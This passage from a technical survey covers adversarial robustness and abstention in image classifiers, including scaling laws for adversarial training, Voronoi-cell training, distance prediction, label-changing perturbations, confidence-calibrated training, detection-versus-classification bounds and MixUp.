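CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adversarial training on them specifies the output in 50,000 small cubes. Synthetic images from a generator add more cubes. To find out how much this helps, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

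$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss on test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but $E$ remains however large both become. With worse synthetic images, $E$ is higher.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of compute, beat it by about one percentage point. With more compute and about 300 million different synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71%.

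The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest training run, which used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, and assumes the same training method and type of network.

Since then the record on RobustBench has risen by only 1.6 points. The current leader has the same architecture as their best network, plus a modification called MeanSparse, which also holds the ImageNet record. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations of the internal features around their averages. These variations matter little for clean accuracy but transmit much of an attack's effect.

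### Voronoi cells instead of balls

A single radius has to suit every image, including those that happen to lie close to another class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replace the ball around each training example with its Voronoi cell, the set of points at least as close to that example as to any other example in the training set $X$:

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \{x' : \|x - x'\| \le \|z - x'\| \ \text{ for all } z \in X,\ z \neq x\}$$

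The cells cover the whole input space, overlap only at their edges, and require no choice of radius. They also extend in the directions that ordinary training does not constrain. For example, if training examples lie along a line in the plane at intervals of 0.1, each cell is a strip 0.1 wide that extends infinitely at right angles to the line.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell support the change with an argument about how densely the training examples must cover the manifold. Let $r$ be the distance from the manifold to the decision axis, so that different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and suppose that every point of a class manifold has a training example of its class within $\delta$. Take an input within $\epsilon$ of the cat manifold. Its nearest cat example is at most $\epsilon + \delta$ away, and every truck example is at least $2r - \epsilon$ away. A classifier that copies the label of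 the nearest training example is therefore right if

$$\epsilon + \delta \le 2r - \epsilon, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \le 2(r - \epsilon)$$

Suppose a classifier is guaranteed to be right only inside balls of radius $r$ around the examples. The input is sure to fall inside a ball only if $\epsilon + \delta \le r$, so $\delta$ can be at most $r - \epsilon$. With $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the nearest-example classifier tolerates a $\delta$ of 1, while the ball-based one tolerates only 0.5.

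A factor of two in spacing makes a large difference in many dimensions. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension $k$, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the ball-based classifier needs more examples than the nearest-neighbour classifier by a factor that grows at least as fast as $2^{k/2}$, which is about 1,000 at $k = 20$. They add that balls fill only a tiny share of the tube around the manifold when the codimension is high. The nearest-neighbour guarantee does not extend to a neural network trained on points from the Voronoi cells, because the network does not look up the nearest example.

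Their algorithm uses a larger region than the definition, approximately the set of points nearer to the training image than to any image of another class. It ignores other examples of the same class because an attacked cat that ends up closer to another cat should still get the label "cat". For each training image, the algorithm finds the ten nearest examples from each of the other classes, or 90 examples on a ten-class dataset. The attack takes gradient steps as usual, but stops before a step that would bring the point closer to one of these examples than to the original image. The network then trains on the last allowed point with the original label.

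On two parallel sheets of codimension 500, Voronoi training averaged 92% accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, against 87% for training on balls. The gain on MNIST was larger. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared their network with one that Mądry and colleagues had trained with a radius of 0.3. The two were about equally robust up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the Voronoi network classified 76.3% of digits correctly and the other 2.6%. Part of this gap reflects the choice of radius. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network on balls of radius 0.4 for long enough, it averaged 76% accuracy over all perturbation sizes, compared with 67% for the network trained at 0.3 and 81% for the Voronoi network.

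On CIFAR-10, Voronoi training and ball training both averaged 29%. The Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images but more robust to large perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only a one-step gradient attack and its repeated version, so stronger attacks might lower all these figures.

### Predicting distance instead of a label

Because Voronoi cells fill the whole input space, a digit classifier that followed them exactly would label television static as whichever digit was nearest. *Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) avoids this by training a network to estimate the distance from the input to each class manifold. The network has one output per class, as an ordinary classifier does, but the outputs are distances, so they needn't add up to one.

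Training requires points whose distance from the manifold is known. To make them, Chetan and Kwatra first estimate the tangent directions at each training example $x$. They find its nearest neighbours in the same class and use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. If the manifold has $m$ dimensions, the top $m$ directions serve as the tangent directions, and everything at right angles to them counts as normal. They then draw a random tangent vector $t$ and a random normal vector $n$ and compute

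$$x' = x + \delta_\top \frac{t}{\|t\|} + \delta_\perp \frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The small tangent step $\delta_\top$ moves the point along the manifold, and the normal step $\delta_\perp$ moves it off. The target distance to the example's own class is $\delta_\perp$. For every other class the target is a fixed high value, 1 in the experiments, because computing the true distance would take a lot of computation. For example, a point 0.1 off the cat manifold has a target of 0.1 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". The original training examples have a target of 0 for their own class. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and target distances.

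These targets fix the slope of the output in normal directions, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. At test time, the classifier picks the class with the smallest predicted distance. If even that distance exceeds a threshold, it can reject the input as belonging to no class.

Chetan and Kwatra tested Distance Learner on spheres and on Swiss rolls, which are sheets rolled up into spirals. The hardest sphere task had two concentric 50-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a 500-dimensional space. Ordinary networks and Distance Learner both classified points on the manifolds with no observed errors, so the comparison depended on attacks. Under a 100-step gradient attack, Distance Learner was far more robust than the ordinary network and about as robust as networks with adversarial training, although it was trained without attacks. On Swiss rolls, it also rejected points far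 from both classes, where the ordinary network was almost 100% confident.

It is unclear whether any of this would work on photographs. Chetan and Kwatra used only synthetic data, and even then their estimate of the manifold was too poor for the robustness test on Swiss rolls, so they took the exact normal directions from the formula that generated the data. The method also requires knowing the manifold's dimension, and estimators disagree on this for real images. Where the manifold curves sharply, a step along the normal can lead back towards another part of it, so the target distance is too large. The amount of data is another obstacle. For the 50-dimensional spheres, a problem with two classes and a very regular shape, they used 500,000 points on the manifolds and 6 million off them.

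### When a small change alters the true label

All these methods assume that an input close to a cat in pixel space is still a cat. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter an input's true label but not a robust classifier's output. An ordinary adversarial example instead exploits a classifier that is too sensitive, so that its output changes even though the true label stays the same.

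They worked with MNIST, where networks withstand the largest perturbations. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and altered the test digit to resemble it without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. A team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original label.

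At a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand-made changes on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. One existing network came with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the hand-made images, this network gave the same label as people only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is usually wrong for these images.

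Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among the images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. These samples were small, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii, those trained at larger radii also followed people's new labels less often. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

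A better model of the manifold might not help. Suppose that every digit is purely black and white, with pixel values of 0 and 1, which is nearly true of MNIST. Any two different images then differ by 1 at some pixel. If no pixel of a 3 changes by more than 0.4, the altered image is at most 0.4 from the original and at least 0.6 from every other digit, measured by the largest difference at any pixel. The nearest data is therefore always the original 3, even if everyone sees a 5. The rule could label the image a 5 only if the manifold also included digits as grey and smudged as the altered one. Robust accuracy also counts the original label as correct whatever people see, so the Voronoi network's 76.3% at a limit of 0.4 isn't clearly an achievement.

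Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST's test digits, like its training digits, are centred and upright. In such images, the number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8, even after changes of 0.4. A network can rely on this feature even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that shifting and rotating the training images made robust networks agree with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did.

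The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph, changing it by the same straight-line distance, and the noise was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the problem at the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object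 of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

If people correctly classified all the attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the level where the scaling formula flattens out. The match is suggestive, but the study had only three human participants, all from the research team. They also misjudged more than a tenth of the same images before the attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise, so the attack caused most of the errors but not all. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network still misclassifies about 1,900 images whose original label was recognisable.

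### Smaller or adaptive radii

One reply is to choose a radius small enough that the true label never changes. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives partial evidence of how this affects accuracy. It reports AutoAttack results for one type of network trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack. At radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, clean accuracy was 89.0%, 85.7% and 79.8%, and robust accuracy was 76.1%, 62.1% and 42.4%. The networks trained at smaller radii were also tested against smaller attacks, so their higher robust accuracy doesn't mean that they are more robust.

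A small radius leaves the output outside it unspecified again, and protection can end abruptly there. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 2.6% just beyond its training radius. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single radius avoids both kinds of error. For an image $x$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns it into another class. Training with a radius larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$ teaches the network the wrong label for the changed image. Training with a smaller radius leaves the network open to attack by larger changes that don't affect the label, such as the noise on the goldfinch.

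Letting the radius vary from image to image helps with crowded regions, and Voronoi cells do this automatically. But the cells adapt to pixel distances between training images, so they don't help where pixel distance doesn't match human judgments of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that matches those judgments perfectly is as hard as the classification task itself. Such a distance would place every cat closer to every other cat than to anything else, so a classifier with one labelled example of each class could label any input correctly by finding the nearest example.

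A less ambitious option is to restrict which perturbations the training attack may use. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) protects the parts of a training image that matter most for recognising it, while test attacks can still alter any pixel. It reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy, and tests robustness with AutoAttack at four perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. A person or another model must mark the important parts of each training image, which is already a step towards recognising what the image shows.

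## Losing confidence or declining to answer

The nearest-label rule gives every input a label, even television static. A classifier that loses confidence away from its training data can decline to label such meaningless inputs. When it declines to label a photograph with a hidden perturbation, it avoids a mistake but also loses the chance to classify the photograph correctly.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a classifier abstains on inputs it is likely to get wrong, from novelty rejection, where it abstains on inputs unlike its training data. For a digit classifier, a sloppy 4 that could be a 9 is ambiguous and a chest X-ray is novel. Ordinary training can make a network unsure about sloppy 4s, because similar shapes appear in the training set with both labels. But the training set contains no novel inputs, so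 ordinary training doesn't teach the network to be unsure about them.

When a classifier should abstain depends on how much worse an error is than no answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the kind of scoring that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average penalty for answering is $10(1-p)$, so the classifier should abstain when $p$ is below 90%. In practice the classifier compares its confidence with this threshold, which works only if confidence is a good estimate of $p$. Away from the training data it often isn't, so most of the methods below change the training.

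### Lowering confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become confident far from the data, tried to make networks less confident on noise images. They made half of these images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixel values, then blurred them all and stretched the contrast. In the simpler of two methods, they added the noise images to the training set and penalised the network's confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on new noise images fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when they searched near each noise image for points that raised the network's confidence, its average confidence at the points they found was 98.5%.

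Their second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training, puts this search into the training loop:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_{k}\ \log p(k \mid u)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images. In the second, $z$ is a noise image and $u$ is the point near it where the network is most confident. The logarithm is 0 if the network is certain and −2.3 if it gives each of ten classes 10%, so minimising the loss lowers confidence at the point found. During training, each search for $u$ took 40 gradient steps. In a stronger test with 200 steps, confidence near noise averaged 11.2%. The error on CIFAR-10 test images was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary training.

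The effect depended on what the unfamiliar images looked like. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. On adversarial examples it fell from 100% to 63%, but this wasn't enough to identify them, because confidence was higher on a natural image than on an adversarial one only 51% of the time.

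The theorem about distant inputs also still applied. Scaling up random noise by a typical factor of 45 made the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident, compared with 8 after ordinary training. When Hein and colleagues moved the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 3.4% of the images, down from 99.9% of images. For the network trained on house numbers, the share was 50%.

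### An extra class

Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, added a "dustbin" output to their classifiers for inputs that belong to none of the ordinary classes. For the dustbin class, they trained their digit classifier on 10,000 images of printed letters and their CIFAR-10 classifier on 30,000 CIFAR-100 images of unrelated things. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled such images with an average confidence of about 91%. The new network put 95.4% of them in the dustbin, but its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 90.5% to 88.6%.

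Abbasi and Gagné also tried one-step adversarial examples made with a different network. The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.6% to 24.5%, with 45.0% of the attacked images correctly classified and 30.5% rejected. Two-step gradient attacks on the network itself succeeded 49% of the time instead of 89%. Two steps are very few, and Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more can raise the success rate, so we can infer little from these results about a determined attacker.

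*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) also uses unrelated images, but its networks have no dustbin and output a measure of uncertainty that separates novelty from ambiguity. When an ordinary network gives every class equal probability, the input could be either novel or ambiguous. A prior network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the numbers.

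With three classes, the outputs (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both predict one third for each class. The first represents ignorance, because it makes every list of class probabilities equally likely. The second represents a well-understood ambiguity, because it concentrates on lists that are close to equal. Malinin and Gales measure the difference by the mutual information, the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual lists. It is about 0.27 for the first output and 0.003 for the second.

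Malinin and Gales trained a prior network to output a sharp distribution around the correct class on CIFAR-10 and a flat one on CIFAR-100. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label and evaded detection. Ten-step attacks that ignored the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time on an ordinary network with a detection threshold and up to 80% of the time on the prior network. When the prior network was also trained to output a flat distribution on one-step adversarial examples, the highest success rate fell to 15%. Attacks designed to change the label without changing the uncertainty produced the intended label almost every time on the ordinary network, and 40% of the time on the adversarially trained prior network after many more steps. Malinin and Gales used at most 100 steps and called for tests with stronger attacks.

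### Confidence that fades with distance

Those methods specify one output for natural images and another for outliers, but not how quickly the output should change in between. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the target depends on the size of the perturbation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, define it as

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

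where $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others, and $1/K$ stands for equal probabilities. The exponent $\rho$ controls how fast the target moves from one to the other, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\epsilon = 0.03$. For a perturbation of 0.003, $\lambda = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the target is 41% for the correct class and 6.5% for each of the others. For a perturbation of 0.015, halfway to the edge of the ball, $\lambda = 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, so the target is almost uniform, with 10.1% for the correct class and just under 10% for each of the others.

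Half the images in each training batch are unaltered. The attack on the other half looks for the highest confidence in any wrong class, because the classifier would reject an input it misclassified with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues reason that a network can sensibly extend a uniform output beyond the ball, but not a confident "cat", which would eventually be applied to images of another class.

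The fading target also resolves a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. Suppose the data consist of a cat at one point and a truck exactly $\epsilon$ away, with cats making up 30% of examples. Adversarial training applies both labels at both points, so the best classifier it can produce answers "truck" everywhere and is wrong 30% of the time. With the fading target, a cat moved to the truck's point has a uniform target, which doesn't compete with the truck's label, so the best classifier makes no errors.

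To test the method, Stutz and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of correctly classified natural images. They ran seven kinds of attack with many restarts, adapted most of them to seek confident mistakes, and kept the most damaging result for each image. They compared the method with adversarial training, which used the same mix of natural and attacked images and could also reject inputs. The table shows the percentage of accepted images that were misclassified, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of attacked noise images that were accepted.

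| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading confidence | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, fading confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per coordinate (seen in training) | 62.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| Up to 0.06 per coordinate | 93.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| Straight-line distance up to 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
| Total change up to 24 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 |
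| Any change to a three-pixel border | 78.7 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 3.7 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 |

The network rejected noise even though it had never trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, however, the method did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, and it hardly helped when that attack was twice as large. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its error rate without rejection was 10.1%, which was lower than the 16.6% for adversarial training but higher than the 8.3% for ordinary training.

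The network's errors under attack may also be more common than these tests suggest, because an attacker must find inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence, and the search can easily miss them. On images of house numbers, the best single run of any attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues take this to mean that the network is harder to attack. It also means that a single run would have greatly understated the error rate, and a better search could raise it further.

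### Detection and classification at half the distance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an adversarial example than to classify it correctly. Many researchers have assumed that detection is easier. A detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr showed how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

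Let $x$ be a photograph of a cat on which the detector is robust, and let $\hat{x}$ be an attacked version within $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier copies the detector's label, which must be "cat". If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector accepts, and copies the detector's label for that input. At least one such input exists, since $x$ itself is close enough. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must also be "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

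The search is intractable for a typical neural network, so the classifier is unusable in practice. Tramèr argues that the result matters anyway, because the construction needs no additional training data. A lack of data, rather than of computing power, appears to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. A surprising claim about a detector's robustness at one distance therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim about a classifier's robustness at half that distance.

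Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at a straight-line distance of 2.9, but the best classifier had only 30% at half that distance. The usual reason was that the developers had tested their detectors on fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

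Abstention may still be worthwhile, since halving the distance can make a large difference to robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, for example, a classifier's robust accuracy was 62.1% at 4/255 but only 42.4% at 8/255. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$, so this classifier would yield a detector with 62.1% robust accuracy at 8/255. The detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. Many natural images are that close to such a point, so the detector's accuracy on natural images could also fall as low as 62.1%, compared with 85.7% for the original classifier. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that ordinary performance trades off against robustness however one chooses the region for abstaining.

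The reduction concerns small changes to natural images. It doesn't limit how well a classifier can reject static or X-rays, which aren't close to any image it should accept.

### The cost of rejecting too much

Tramèr's definition counts it as an error when a detector rejects a natural image, but not when it rejects a slightly altered one. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejecting slightly altered images can also cause serious problems. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over. They found that an MNIST classifier trained with confidence-calibrated training rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits, but that for 99.3% of test digits it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less. This is unsurprising, because with the $\epsilon$ of 0.3 that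 Stutz and colleagues used for MNIST, the target confidence is already down to 55% at a change of 0.02.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, saw the same behaviour on digits attacked using another network. At a perturbation of 0.05, a confidence-calibrated network would have labelled 91.2% of the digits correctly, but with a threshold of 30% it rejected all of them. It made no errors on larger perturbations either, but these were standard attacks, which aren't designed to find confident mistakes.

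Chen and colleagues propose charging more for rejecting small perturbations than large ones. In the simplest case, rejection counts as an error up to a distance of $\alpha\epsilon$ and costs nothing from there to $\epsilon$. Take any two-class classifier and make it abstain within $s\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. If it wrongly rejects an input at distance $\alpha\epsilon$, then the boundary was within $(\alpha+s)\epsilon$ of the original image. If it accepts a wrong label at distance $\epsilon$, then it had already crossed the boundary within $(1-s)\epsilon$. Its robust error is therefore at most that of the original classifier at distance

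$$\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+s)\,\epsilon,\ (1-s)\,\epsilon\}$$

The best choice is $s = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\epsilon' = (1+\alpha)\,\epsilon/2$. If rejecting altured images never carries a penalty, $\alpha = 0$ and the distance halves, as in Tramèr's theorem. With $\alpha = 1/2$ it falls only to $3\epsilon/4$, and with $\alpha = 1$ abstention doesn't help. Chen and colleagues train a classifier to reject inputs whose surroundings have inconsistent labels. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the combined penalty for errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

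Fentham and colleagues tried to correct small errors instead of rejecting the input. They trained 16 networks, each of which sorts digits into two groups. The 16 outputs form a code. If it differs from a digit's code in at most three places, the system corrects it to match. Otherwise, it rejects the input. At a perturbation of 0.05, this gave 97.6% correct answers and 0.8% rejections. At 0.3, however, 87.1% of the answers were wrong, and even without correction the error rate was 43.5%.

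### Abstention when test inputs can be anything

Unrelated training images cover only part of the far region. In Hein and colleagues' first method, the network learned to give low confidence on noise images but not on points close to them. Malinin and Gales similarly attribute the weakness of their first prior network to its outliers, which were all natural photographs and left regions off the manifold uncovered. A worst-case search around each outlier covers more, and the fading-confidence network shows that low confidence can also spread to inputs unlike any in training. But neither guarantees low confidence everywhere.

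*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains a guarantee without trying to cover the input space in advance. Its classifier looks at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may choose freely, before deciding which to reject. The classifier must be able to abstain because the training data may give no information about labels elsewhere, for instance if they all sit at a single point. It also needs the batch, because an attacker who finds one error could otherwise repeat it and push the error rate to 100%.

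The theory assumes that there are two labels, and that the same rule assigns the true labels in training and testing. It also assumes that this rule belongs to a known class of functions with VC dimension $d$. The VC dimension is a measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for some sets of three points but for no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

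The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier $h$ that fits the training data. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no such function disagrees with $h$ on many of the remaining test inputs. The true labelling rule is one of the functions it considers, and that rule disagrees with $h$ wherever $h$ is wrong, so the algorithm can't stop while $h$ is wrong on many accepted inputs. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

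With $n$ training inputs and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on the adversary's batch and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 5.9%. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is realistic for a deep network, the bound stays above 100% until $n$ exceeds 50 million. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve much on the dependence on $d/n$ in the worst case. If no function in the class is perfect and the best one has an error rate of $\eta$, the guarantee can't be better than roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$.

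The theorem limits how often the algorithm rejects ordinary inputs, but not how often it rejects unfamiliar ones. If test inputs never overlap with the training distribution, the algorithm may reject all of them. Rejecting everything is reasonable when the inputs are static but disappointing when they are photographs with an invisible perturbation. In a small experiment on handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm that doesn't use labels was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted. It mostly rejected either capitals, which were absent from training, or repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong.

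A classifier that must decide about inputs one at a time can follow a stricter rule and answer only where all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites a proof that this strategy is optimal. In the two-input example, where the data lie on the horizontal axis, any value of $w_2$ fits. For the point (1, 0.01), a classifier with weights (1, 0) answers "cat" and one with weights (1, −200) answers "truck". A classifier that follows the rule therefore abstains at every point off the axis, however close. To answer near the manifold, it needs a further restriction on the classifiers it compares, such as a limit on their steepness.

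Theorists are still working on such guarantees. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds for when an adversary inserts examples into the data. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time when there may be no perfect classifier in the class.

### Learned and certified rejection

Learned rejection methods usually either assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, or fix the share of inputs to answer and try to select the inputs that will produce the fewest errors. *AbstainGNN* (2026) calls these cost-based and coverage-based methods, respectively. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) trained a classifier and its region of abstention together, and compared this with an adversarially trained classifier that abstains near its decision boundary.

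Certified methods prove that no allowed perturbation can cause an accepted error, so the results don't depend on which attacks someone has tried. If $a$ is an extra abstain class and $y$ the correct class, the proof must establish for every wrong class $k$ that

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max\{f_y(x') - f_k(x'),\ f_a(x') - f_k(x')\} \ge 0$$

At every point in the ball, either the correct class or the abstain class then scores at least as high as $k$. Interval bound propagation can check this by replacing each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculating the resulting ranges layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2u - v$, with $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges become looser with each layer, so the check can fail even on safe inputs.

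*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami et al., 2022) used several abstain classes instead of one. Adding them didn't help on its own, because the network assigned all adversarial examples to a few of them. With a penalty that balanced their use, certified accuracy improved by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class. Certified accuracy is still low. Among the certified results that Tramèr compared, the detector had 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, close to the 39% of a certified classifier at 4/255. This nearly matches the factor of two in perturbation size that the reduction implies.

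Randomised smoothing is another way to certify predictions. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and abstains if the most common label isn't common enough to certify. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that smoothed classifiers abstain more often on difficult tasks. In its experiments on privacy attacks, the smoothed classifier always had to give a label, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained.

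*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee an error rate without assuming a particular data distribution. Conformal prediction sets the threshold for accepting an input using labelled examples held back from training. A higher threshold lowers the error rate but rejects more inputs. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-back examples, so it helps with ambiguous inputs but doesn't cover inputs off the manifold.

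## Filling the space between classes to raise accuracy

Generalisation depends only on a classifier's outputs for natural inputs, but a rule about its outputs off the manifold can still help, because the same parameters determine both. Such a rule excludes some of the networks that fit the training images, and accuracy rises if most of the excluded networks do badly on new images. The methods below were designed to raise accuracy, and few of their developers tested robustness.

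### Blending images and labels

MixUp puts the interpolation rule into practice. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of two random training examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Each label $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, while a smaller $\alpha$ makes most blends look almost like one of the two images.

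If a cat photograph is mixed with a truck photograph at $\lambda = 0.7$, a pixel with value 0.9 in the cat photograph and 0.1 in the truck photograph becomes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, and the target is 70% cat and 30% truck. The loss is $-0.7\log p(\text{cat}) - 0.3\log p(\text{truck})$, which is 0.61 if the network outputs exactly the target and 1.39 if it outputs 99% cat and 1% truck.

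MixUp cut one standard network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gain was larger with longer training. MixUp cut the error rate from 23.5% to 23.3% with 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% with 200.

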